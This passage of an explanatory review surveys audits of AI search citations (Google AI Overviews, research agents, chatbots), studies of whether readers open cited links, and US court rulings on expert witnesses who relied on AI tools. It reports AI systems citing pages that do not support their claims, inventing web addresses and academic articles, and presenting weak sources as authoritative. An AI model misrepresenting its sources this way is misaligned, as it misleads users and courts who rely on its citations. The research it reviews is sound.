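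Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked ordinary answers on a much larger scale. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States, about half of them on sport. Google answered 7,583 of these (13.7%) with an AI Overview, but the share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

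The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Most of the other 11.0% were omissions, in which no cited page mentioned the claim. In 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. In another 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other.

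Xu and colleagues treat the 11.0% rate as an upper bound because they couldn't read the social media posts that some overviews cited, and weather pages had often changed by the time they collected them. If the unread posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the language model's verdicts and disagreed with only two.

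Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a far worse result for the same product. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a checkable citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

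Question difficulty seems to explain only a little of the gap in Agnoli and colleagues' own data, though they suggest it is part of the reason their figure is lower. Before correction for the checker's errors, the rate of support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, and the results were similar for short, single questions. The topic is not an obvious explanation either, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, though only 74 of their overviews were about health.

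Xu and colleagues checked individual claims, while Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements, counting a statement as unsupported if any part lacked support. Xu's overviews had about thirteen claims each and Agnoli's had about seven statements, so a statement may contain roughly two claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the other, a statement with two claims has a 79% chance (0.89 × 0.89). On this rough estimate, the difference in units accounts for about a third of the gap.

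The two studies also differed in which pages could count as support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, which had eight on average. Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages attached to the particular statement, which is closer to what a reader does by clicking the link beside a sentence. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what that reader will find, while the higher one better shows whether the overview as a whole strayed from its sources. The rest of the gap may come from the different checking software or from changes to Google's product between April and September.

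### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. Well-supported overviews scored about the same for accuracy and completeness as poorly supported ones. The correlation between support and score was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and 0.06 for the short questions. The 320 overviews with no citations also scored about the same as the rest.

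The model may have answered from memory and added the links afterwards, or the pages may have been out of date. The study can't show which explanation is correct. In either case, a reader who confirms that a health answer matches its source learns very little about whether the advice is good.

Xu and colleagues concluded that a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claims attributed to it. Google could therefore switch to better pages and still misreport them just as often.

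### Research agents

Research agents do no better at citing pages that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested models on 130 questions from two established collections, and the cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the leading commercial models' claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5 Mini, which produced the most cited claims, scored lowest. Claude Opus 4.6, though newer than Opus 4.5, reached only 54%.

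One of their rules probably makes the agents look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. People often cite this way, but a model's link may apply only to the last sentence. Readers face the same uncertainty because the report doesn't show which sentences a link covers.

Rao and colleagues tested whether the cited web addresses had ever existed. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had no record of it. Research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and ordinary models with web search invented 4.8%. The agents' rate reflects Google's agent more than agents in general, because Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only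 3.5%.

Broken links are fairly simple to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had marked as bad. But even a perfect link checker would have passed the bixonimania preprints while they were online.

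### Better or worse sources than ordinary search

Audits seem to contradict one another on whether AI Overviews cite better sources than Google's ordinary results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI answers cited significantly more low-credibility websites than the ordinary results did. Half of the AI answers about Covid had no references, compared with 8% of other AI answers. The researchers collected 2.8 million search results in 2024 and 2025 by repeating 11,372 English queries from up to 243 countries, so the questions were much less varied than the total suggests.

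Xu and colleagues found the opposite in their main comparison. They used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, while the links on the first page of results averaged 0.611.

That first page averaged about 32 links, half of which led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. Few people read that far down. When Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with only the first three links, the ordinary results did slightly better. Agnoli and colleagues, who used the first five results for each health question, also found a small advantage for ordinary search. Google's overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while its ordinary results relied more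 on government and academic health services.

| Audit | Period and queries | Ordinary results in the comparison | Sources in AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 2024 and 2025, general queries from up to 243 countries | First page | Less credible |
| Xu and colleagues | Spring 2026, trending US queries | First three links | Slightly less credible |
| Xu and colleagues | Spring 2026, trending US queries | First ten links | Slightly more credible |
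| Xu and colleagues | Spring 2026, trending US queries | All links on the first page | Clearly more credible |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026, US health questions | First five results | Slightly worse on four measures, level on two |

The choice of comparison therefore explains much of the conflict. Timing and the type of query may also explain some of it. Google had several months to change the product between the 2025 data and the spring of 2026, and trending sports queries draw on different websites from general knowledge questions.

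Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that Aral's team used broad credibility categories and missed differences within them. This is less convincing, because the overviews still came out ahead when Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings from the organisation that Aral's team had used. But Aral's team simplified those ratings further, so the categories may have played some part.

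The average source in an AI Overview is about as credible as the first three search results, with a gap of only 0.017 on the PC1 scale. But the overviews often cite different sources from those on the results page. Agnoli and colleagues found that they cited only 44% of the top five results, and in Xu's audit about 30% of the cited websites didn't appear on the first page.

### What a credibility rating measures

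These comparisons are only as reliable as the ratings they use, and most websites have no rating. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates media outlets, and could match only about a fifth of the websites in either kind of result. They also counted its "medium" category as low credibility, which groups outlets with uneven records with conspiracy sites. The PC1 ratings covered 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page.

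Including the websites that have no rating could change the results. If an AI tool answers a question about a sleep supplement by citing the seller's product page, four small blogs and one article from a well-known newspaper, the newspaper may be the only source with a rating. The answer would then look well sourced, even if most of it came from the seller.

A rating also usually applies to a whole website. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, publishes opinion pieces from the public in a separate section. All the Vísir pages that reviewers in Einarsson's study marked as untrustworthy came from that section. A rating for *Cureus* would not assess the paper on bixonimania. Rule 703's test has the same gap because it applies to types of material.

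Agnoli and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring individual pages. Four of their six measures come from criteria published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and give a page credit for naming its authors, citing sources, giving dates and disclosing funding. These details help readers see where a page's claims come from, but they don't show that the claims are right. The supplement seller's page would do fairly well because it has a date and discloses that the company paid for the study. Overviews that cited pages with higher scores on these criteria were very slightly less accurate and complete. The other two measures, which look for a credentialed author or institution and for advice to work with a doctor, had a weak positive correlation with answer quality (0.10).

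Agreement between ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the alternative ratings that supported Xu's result had gone into PC1, so counting them as fully separate evidence would be like counting the four bloggers who copied the seller as separate sources. A more independent measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from the links between sites, showed no significant difference between AI Overviews and ordinary results.

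### Asking people to judge the sources

Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union, Einarsson and colleagues studied Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland. They generated 287 questions about the debate and had Google's Gemini answer each one twice, once from an archive of editor-approved articles and once from the open web.

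Reviewers flagged only about 10% of all citations in the web answers they examined, but 35% of the answers contained at least one flagged source because answers cited nearly six sources on average. If flagged sources were distributed at random, an answer with six sources would have a 47% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9⁶). The actual share was lower because flagged sources tended to appear together.

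In their written comments, reviewers most often objected that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a secondary report when the original was available. These are reasonable grounds for caution, though an opinion piece is a good source for what its writer thinks. Citing one becomes laundering when the answer presents the writer's opinion as an established fact.

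The reviewers, whom the study calls domain experts, were five social science students with a background in European affairs. Only six answers had a source that two reviewers flagged independently, too few to show whether reviewers would generally agree. The reviewers could also see where each source came from, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' views on the EU may have influenced their judgements. The 35% is best read as the share of answers in which one informed reader objected to a source.

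The developers had tried to prevent this by instructing the model to prefer primary and authoritative sources, avoid blogs and partisan sites, and favour a list of trusted domains. In a separate experiment, only 21% of citations went to those domains even with the list in place, and removing it lowered the share to 12%.

That experiment also showed that an audit's results can be unstable. In the original web answers, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and the audiences of the news outlets it did cite leaned to the right of the population. A few days later, the same model answered the same questions under nearly the same instructions, except that it had to give citations in a fixed format. This time it cited RÚV 50 times, and the political lean disappeared. An audit from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to a product in late 2026, and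 even one from last week may not apply to a slightly different version.

### Sources that a machine wrote

Some of the pages that AI answers cite were themselves written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%.

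The detector seems more likely to miss AI-written text than to flag human writing by mistake. In one test, it flagged none of 200 human-written texts. In another, it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had linked to AI-generated content. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23% (16% divided by 0.69). That estimate is rough because AI may not have written all 105 articles, and the cited pages may be easier or harder to classify.

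The 16% measures how the text was probably produced and doesn't directly measure how many of the pages contain errors. A hospital might use a language model to draft a leaflet and have a doctor check every line, and the detector would treat that leaflet the same as a page nobody had read before publication.

The greater concern is that the claim may not come from anyone who knew the subject. A court could at least try to summon an absent witness, but some AI-written pages have nobody to summon. Such a page may also summarize other websites, so an answer that cites both the page and those websites counts the same evidence twice.

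The AI-generated sources mostly come from obscure websites. The 25 most cited sites received nearly a quarter of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Wikipedia was the most cited site, and government websites received a third of the citations to these 25 sites. A user who sees a familiar name can therefore be fairly confident that people wrote the page, but most citations lead to sites outside the top 25.

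### The case for AI summaries

The audits also contain good news about AI search. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google's overviews perform "better than its critics often claim", and the evidence on social media supports this. For health queries, social media and similar platforms made up 27% of the links on the first page and 11% of the links in the overviews. Someone who would otherwise have read those posts is probably better off with the overview.

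The overviews also did well on emergency referrals. For 413 HealthBench questions that test this, 94.9% of the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency. Most of the accuracy points they lost in Agnoli's study were for missing information, and a short summary will always leave something out. The overviews did much worse where physicians had named a specific mistake to avoid, such as monitoring a drug every two weeks when it can become toxic within days. In 22.2% of those cases, the overview contained a claim the physicians had warned against.

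Open web search also answers questions that a carefully chosen collection can't. Reviewers of the Icelandic service judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from the approved archive. Most of the archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so it contained little about the politics of 2026. When the archive lacked the necessary material, the model usually reported this instead of guessing.

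Where the archive did cover a question, its answers were often better. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting web search use the archive as well, which they blocked during the study to test the system's other sources. The service could then draw on vetted articles where they exist and search the web for recent events, though someone would have to keep the archive up to date.

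## Whether readers check the sources they are given

Links can protect readers from a bad source only if readers open them, and few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and reran their 68,879 Google searches to see which ones produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% compared with 16%).

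Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study has weaknesses. Pew reran the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one it recorded, and it collected only the first three links in each summary. Summaries also appear more often for questions, which people can often answer without visiting a website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) later analyzed the same kind of browsing data and found that the difference in clicks remained after controlling for the query and each user's habits. It could not establish the cause.

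A field experiment gives better evidence of cause. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes one by Agarwal and Sen (2026), who followed 1,000 users for two weeks. Xu and colleagues report that, in a randomized field experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, with no gain in satisfaction. Pew's data showed a larger drop in clicks, 47%, part of which may be due to differences between queries.

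Fewer clicks on ordinary results don't necessarily mean less checking, because before AI summaries people often had to open a page just to get an answer. The 1% figure is more relevant because those readers already had an answer.

Even readers who click on a citation may be doing so for reasons other than doubt. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, an AI research tool for scientists. Users clicked links at an average rate of 5.5% in reports that a language model graded as high quality and 3.8% in those graded as low quality. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, the worse reports should have attracted more clicks. The researchers treat clicks as a sign of success, partly because people who click are more likely to return.

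In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of each answer. This gave the students a reason to check the references, though the researchers didn't mention them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, and it was high even for Qwen, whose references scored worst for accuracy. The sample was tiny, the products date from July 2025, and hovers and clicks don't capture everything a person reads.

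### What an unopened citation does

References can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or invented.

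References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references did so just as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for three of the nine topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of police, and inflation policy. References also encouraged some checking, since people clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but not enough to make them trust the answers with invalid references less.

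Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, interviewed 20 students as they used Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. In most cases, seeing citations was enough to reassure them. One student said that if an answer gave her the information she needed, "I don't want to spend more time on it". Another, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a citation and found a training course with "thyme" in its name, about talking to people in distress. The student was confused but still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

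Seymour and colleagues suggest that students trust Copilot's citations because they have learned to trust academic footnotes. Twenty interviews at one university can't show how common this is. The students knew they should check important answers, but many would have done so with a search engine, which is also where Copilot gets its material. Their search may therefore return the same page or copies of it.

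AI summaries can also sway readers when the opposing evidence is on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. (These are not the Xu and colleagues who audited Google's overviews.) Every page had twelve results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had an AI summary that drew on these results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

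The summaries moved people's attitudes about 0.4 points on a six-point scale towards the side they presented. They contained only information already in the results, and participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle. The results weren't clickable, so the experiment can't show how many people would have opened them. It does show that listing balanced sources under a one-sided answer doesn't cancel the answer's effect.

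### Who checks, and what it achieves

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) mainly measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

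Most participants either visited at least one source that wasn't an AI tool on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check such sources, as were those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages the users visited were links the chatbot had supplied. Most people who checked ran their own search. Counting clicks on citations therefore misses much of the checking, and a very low click rate doesn't prove that readers accept everything they are told.

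Checking didn't clearly help, though. Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted more AI sources were more accurate. These results don't fairly compare the two kinds of source, because people chose their own sources and the researchers had picked questions on which search results are misleading. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The answer was a tigress, but many pages about deadly animals would lead a careless reader to answer mosquitoes. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of source made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

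### Designs that change behaviour

If people rarely open links, a designer can put more of the useful information next to the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this idea. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and appeared in one of six formats.

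| Format | What participants saw | Result before they learned whether the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | The answer alone | Often no different from the other formats |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence below the answer | Trusted more than percentages |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% | Lowest trust |
| Confidence bubble | The same high or low rating, displayed more prominently | Lower marks than sources with wording for giving enough information to judge accuracy |
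| Source icons | Icons for the sources below the answer | Trusted more than percentages, and a better overall impression than percentages or bubbles |
| Source icons with wording | Icons plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check | Highest marks for giving enough information to judge accuracy |

All these differences were small. More worryingly, participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones, with averages of 3.63 and 3.78 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, yet the marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. None of the four formats that expressed confidence made people significantly better at telling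 right answers from wrong ones.

The differences in trust between formats disappeared once the researchers revealed which answers were correct. This is unsurprising, because people don't need a confidence label once they know the answer. But people lost more trust in a chatbot that had been confidently wrong, which gives companies some reason not to overstate confidence.

The interviews suggest one reason confidence labels could make laundering worse. Some people took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it measured how closely the answer matched its source. One person took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so that she wouldn't need to, even though the system may not have vetted anything.

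The experiment used screenshots, so nobody could open a source. It tested how the presence of sources affects people, not what they learn from reading them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four working designs in a writing task, with sources shown in cards that appeared on hovering, in collapsible lists, in a sidebar or in a footer. Over the course of the task, people used more citations with the first three designs and fewer with the footer. But clicks through to the full text stayed below one per round in every design.

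The most encouraging result comes from a different kind of citation, which links a claim to the data analysis behind it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors do on a website. Users can click on a claim, such as "67.3% of South African mobile users added items to their carts", to see the analysis. In one of two online experiments, the chatbot made no mistakes, and people tended to rate its claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the other, it sometimes made mistakes, and people appeared to rate its wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation.

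These citations seem to have helped people separate good claims from bad ones, unlike the references that Li and Aral tested. They probably helped because they lead to the evidence itself, so a reader can check the number. A citation to the supplement seller's page leads only to the seller's own claim.

Aral and colleagues want AI companies to link every nontrivial claim to a specific passage and to mark claims on which reputable sources disagree. These links would make misquotation much easier to catch. Marking disagreement would do more than the links to stop unvetted sources from being laundered, but only if the system had found the dissenting sources.

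Companies may have little commercial reason to adopt the designs that best encourage readers to check sources. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study of news readers who said they preferred detailed disclosures about the use of AI. Those disclosures led them to check sources more, but lowered their reported trust and subscriptions.

### Why people don't check

People may skip checking sources because it takes too much time and trouble. They may also trust the tool more than it deserves, or they may sensibly delegate the work to it, as most people do with a good accountant. All three would produce the same low click rate on source links, but they call for different responses.

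A simple calculation separates them. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that one answer in twenty is wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and checking takes two minutes. Checking then pays only if a wrong answer would cost the reader more than 80 minutes (2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5)). For a recipe it probably wouldn't. For the driver who is thinking of dropping his lawsuit, it certainly would.

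If checking takes too much effort, c is higher than it needs to be, and a better design can lower it. If trust is misplaced, the reader underestimates p. Delegation is reasonable when the reader estimates all four quantities about right and the check still isn't worth making.

Laundering mainly lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error. When the page matches the answer and doesn't name its author, a reader learns very little by opening it. If a check caught only one laundered error in twenty, the loss from an error would have to exceed 800 minutes, more than thirteen hours, for a two-minute check to be worthwhile. A sensible reader might therefore skip the check because the link is so uninformative, and making the link easier to click would not change that.

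An experiment could tell the explanations apart by changing one quantity at a time. To test whether the effort of checking deters readers, researchers could place the relevant passage and its author's credentials beside the claim for half of them and see whether more of that half caught bad sources. To test whether readers trust the tool too much, they could ask people how often it is wrong and then tell half of them the measured rate. If people who had guessed too low then checked much more, that would show their trust was misplaced. To test whether readers delegate sensibly, researchers could vary how much money a wrong answer costs. Sensible delegators should check more as that amount rises, and should lose little from the answers they leave unchecked.

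The existing studies only hint at why readers don't check sources. Some of Warren's interviewees admitted that they wouldn't open sources when they were in a rush, which suggests that time is one reason. But Yazan's participants had a search button on every page and 63 of them still didn't check any ordinary website, while trust in chatbots strongly predicted who checked. This suggests misplaced trust, since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Relying on the chatbot could also have been reasonable, because each question was worth only ten pence and participants had little way of knowing how unreliable it was.

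In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people said important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to check, as the delegation account predicts. However, people may overstate how much they check. Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never verified answers. Aral and colleagues also cite two randomized experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Delegation may thus work well most of the time but occasionally fail badly.

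Laboratory tasks can't show how much each contributes. Participants answer questions they didn't choose, lose almost nothing by being wrong, and often know that someone is watching. The age of the products also matters. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had got wrong, but found that current models could answer most of them. As errors become rarer, skipping a check becomes more reasonable, but readers also get less practice at noticing the errors that remain.

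### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone else

Disclosure could be worthwhile even if 99 readers in 100 ignored it, as long as the hundredth found the bad source and got it fixed. Similarly, most people never read the safety report on their car, but they benefit because some people do.

Even if few readers open sources, a popular answer will probably have at least one who does. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of opening a source, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers will do so (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With only ten readers, the chance is just under 10%. But a reader must also recognise the problem and report it, which makes a report much less likely. If one in ten of those who open the source recognise the problem, and one in ten of those report it (both rates are invented), an answer needs about 30,000 readers for a 95% chance of at least one report.

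The argument first requires that readers see the same answer, or at least answers that rely on the same source. But search results vary. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an AI Overview appeared when someone repeated a query. Chatbot answers vary further because they depend on what each user has already typed, and a research agent's report may have only one reader.

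People who check a source must also be able to judge it, and someone has to act on what they find. The journal article that cited the bixonimania hoax was not retracted until about two years after the first fake papers appeared, too late to help people who had already asked a chatbot about sore eyes.

Finally, the warning has to reach other readers and be more reliable than the answer it corrects. Li and Aral tested one possible way to reach them by displaying the share of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. The researchers picked these numbers at random, but people still trusted answers with low shares less than answers with high ones. People who saw the shares also clicked less. If most votes come from readers who never opened a source, a high score can make an answer seem more credible than it should.

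The few people who check sources protect other readers better when checking is their job. In court, the opposing lawyer investigates an expert's sources on behalf of jurors who can't. Before the Icelandic information service opened to the public, five reviewers examined its answers and sources, and Einarsson and colleagues argue that public services should measure how trustworthy their sources are and publish the results. Such a review can find weak sites that would appear in thousands of later answers. It can't cover every question, so someone with an unusual question about a damaged disc may still be the only person who sees the answer.

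## Experts who relied on AI tools, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American judges have ruled on several experts who let AI tools write their reports, supply their citations or confirm their opinions. It is as if the physician in the driver's case had asked a search tool how fast spinal damage develops and repeated its answer to the jury. When an expert witness copies an AI answer into her report, at least one reader, the opposing lawyer, is paid to check it.

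Federal judges decide most of these disputes under Rule 702, the general rule on expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must show that her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that she applied reliably to the case. Many courts used to leave weaknesses on these points for the jury to weigh. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, gives this practice as one reason for a 2023 amendment. The rule's text now requires the judge to find that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement before the jury hears it.

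An AI tool fits these requirements awkwardly because it can be the expert's source, her method and her assistant all at once.

### A 172-page report in 72 hours

*In re Celsius Network* (2023) arose from the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency lender. An expert submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had written on his instructions within 72 hours, less time than he took to read it. He testified that human authors would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report.

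The judge excluded the expert's report. The ruling, as quoted by Drug and Device Law Blog, which is written by defence-side lawyers, found that the expert had not reviewed the underlying material for any source the report cited and didn't know what his team had done to review it. No standards governed how the AI system worked, and the report contained duplicated paragraphs and factual mistakes.

These reasons would apply even if every work in the report existed, because the expert would still have been vouching for material he hadn't read. That makes *Celsius* a laundering case, and the closest a court has come to judging the kind of report a research agent writes. It is an imperfect test because the report was also plainly careless. A judge could find it harder to exclude a tidy report, although an expert who hasn't read his sources still can't show that they are sufficient.

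Courts reached this result under existing law. In 2022 a federal judge in Maryland rejected testimony from an expert who fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go", relying on his untested belief that the model suited the case. In 2023 a federal court in California excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of paragraphs copied from websites, with no AI involved.

### The trustee, the house and Copilot

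*Matter of Weber* (2024), decided by the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, contains the fullest discussion of an expert's use of AI. Owen Weber accused his aunt, who managed his trust, of keeping a house in the Bahamas that she should have sold. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the house in 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund.

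The judge had several reasons to reject the estimate before he considered the use of AI. The trust didn't own the house until 2008. Ranson left out the $485,000 from its sale in 2022. He also skipped an analysis because it cost too much, though he called it the industry standard. His account of the island's economy relied on a telephone conversation with someone named Robin Brownrigg, which the judge called hearsay.

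Ranson had also used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculations. On the stand, he could not recall what he had asked it, name its sources, or explain how it produced an answer. Nobody testified about whether Copilot's figures accounted for fund fees or taxes.

So the judge asked Copilot himself what $250,000 in the fund would have grown to from the end of 2004 to January 2021, and it gave $949,070.97. On two other court computers, Copilot gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. None of these matched Ranson's number. The judge concluded that any variation at all called Copilot's reliability into question.

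The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, but even identical answers would not have shown that the figure was right. A better check would have been to compare the growth implied by Copilot's first answer, about 8.6% a year, with the fund's published returns. The judge then tried an even weaker check, asking Copilot whether it was reliable. It replied "You bet" and recommended having experts verify anything meant for court. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this "a bit of a parlor trick", because Copilot doesn't reason its way to such replies. The replies show that its developers wanted users to be careful, but they are little evidence that its arithmetic is right.

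New York courts apply the older *Frye* test instead of Rule 702. The test asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Ranson insisted that AI tools are generally accepted among fiduciary specialists, but he couldn't name a single publication on their use. The judge contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted AI-assisted software for analysing DNA. Experts in that case had explained the software's formulas and processes at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

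He then announced that in future cases lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. This rule didn't decide the outcome, because Ranson's testimony had already failed. It also may not cover what Ranson did. The judge applied it to evidence that AI generates, as distinct from evidence that people prepare with AI's help, and checking one's own figures with Copilot looks more like the second kind.

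### Articles that did not exist

The best-known ruling, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), concerns a different failure, false citations. Minnesota was defending a law against political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. The state's expert on the dangers of deepfakes, Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, used a language model to help draft his declaration. The declaration cited two academic articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

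The federal judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected version. She was troubled that Hancock normally checked citations with reference software for his academic articles but had not done so for a statement he signed under penalty of perjury. She found that the false citations had destroyed his credibility, whatever the merits of his views on deepfakes. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, a review of these cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the court didn't fault him simply for using AI.

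A milder case came up four months later in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright suit against the company that makes the Claude models. An expert declaration on Anthropic's side cited a real article, which a person had found through a Google search, and linked to it correctly. But Claude introduced errors while formatting the citation, giving the article a title that didn't exist and listing authors who had never worked together. The court struck one paragraph and counted the mistake against the credibility of the whole declaration.

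The most damaging example came in August 2026. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert's report in *LeDoux v. Outliers* because it cited academic articles that AI had made up. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted that she had helped prepare expert reports in the case and that the false citations came from two AI tools. She claimed she hadn't understood how to use the tools. The experts apparently hadn't checked the citations either. Without the report, the plaintiff didn't have enough evidence to go to trial, and the court permanently dismissed her claims.

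Courts don't always exclude experts who used AI. In the Valsartan litigation, which concerned a blood pressure drug, a special master let an expert's testimony stand and addressed the use of AI through costs and cross-examination.

The Drug and Device Law Blog argues that the court in *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason. It contends that invented citations distract judges from the more basic problem that an expert who copies an AI tool's output is no longer giving her own opinion. Courts have long refused to let one expert simply repeat another's opinion, and the blog argues that they should treat AI output the same way.

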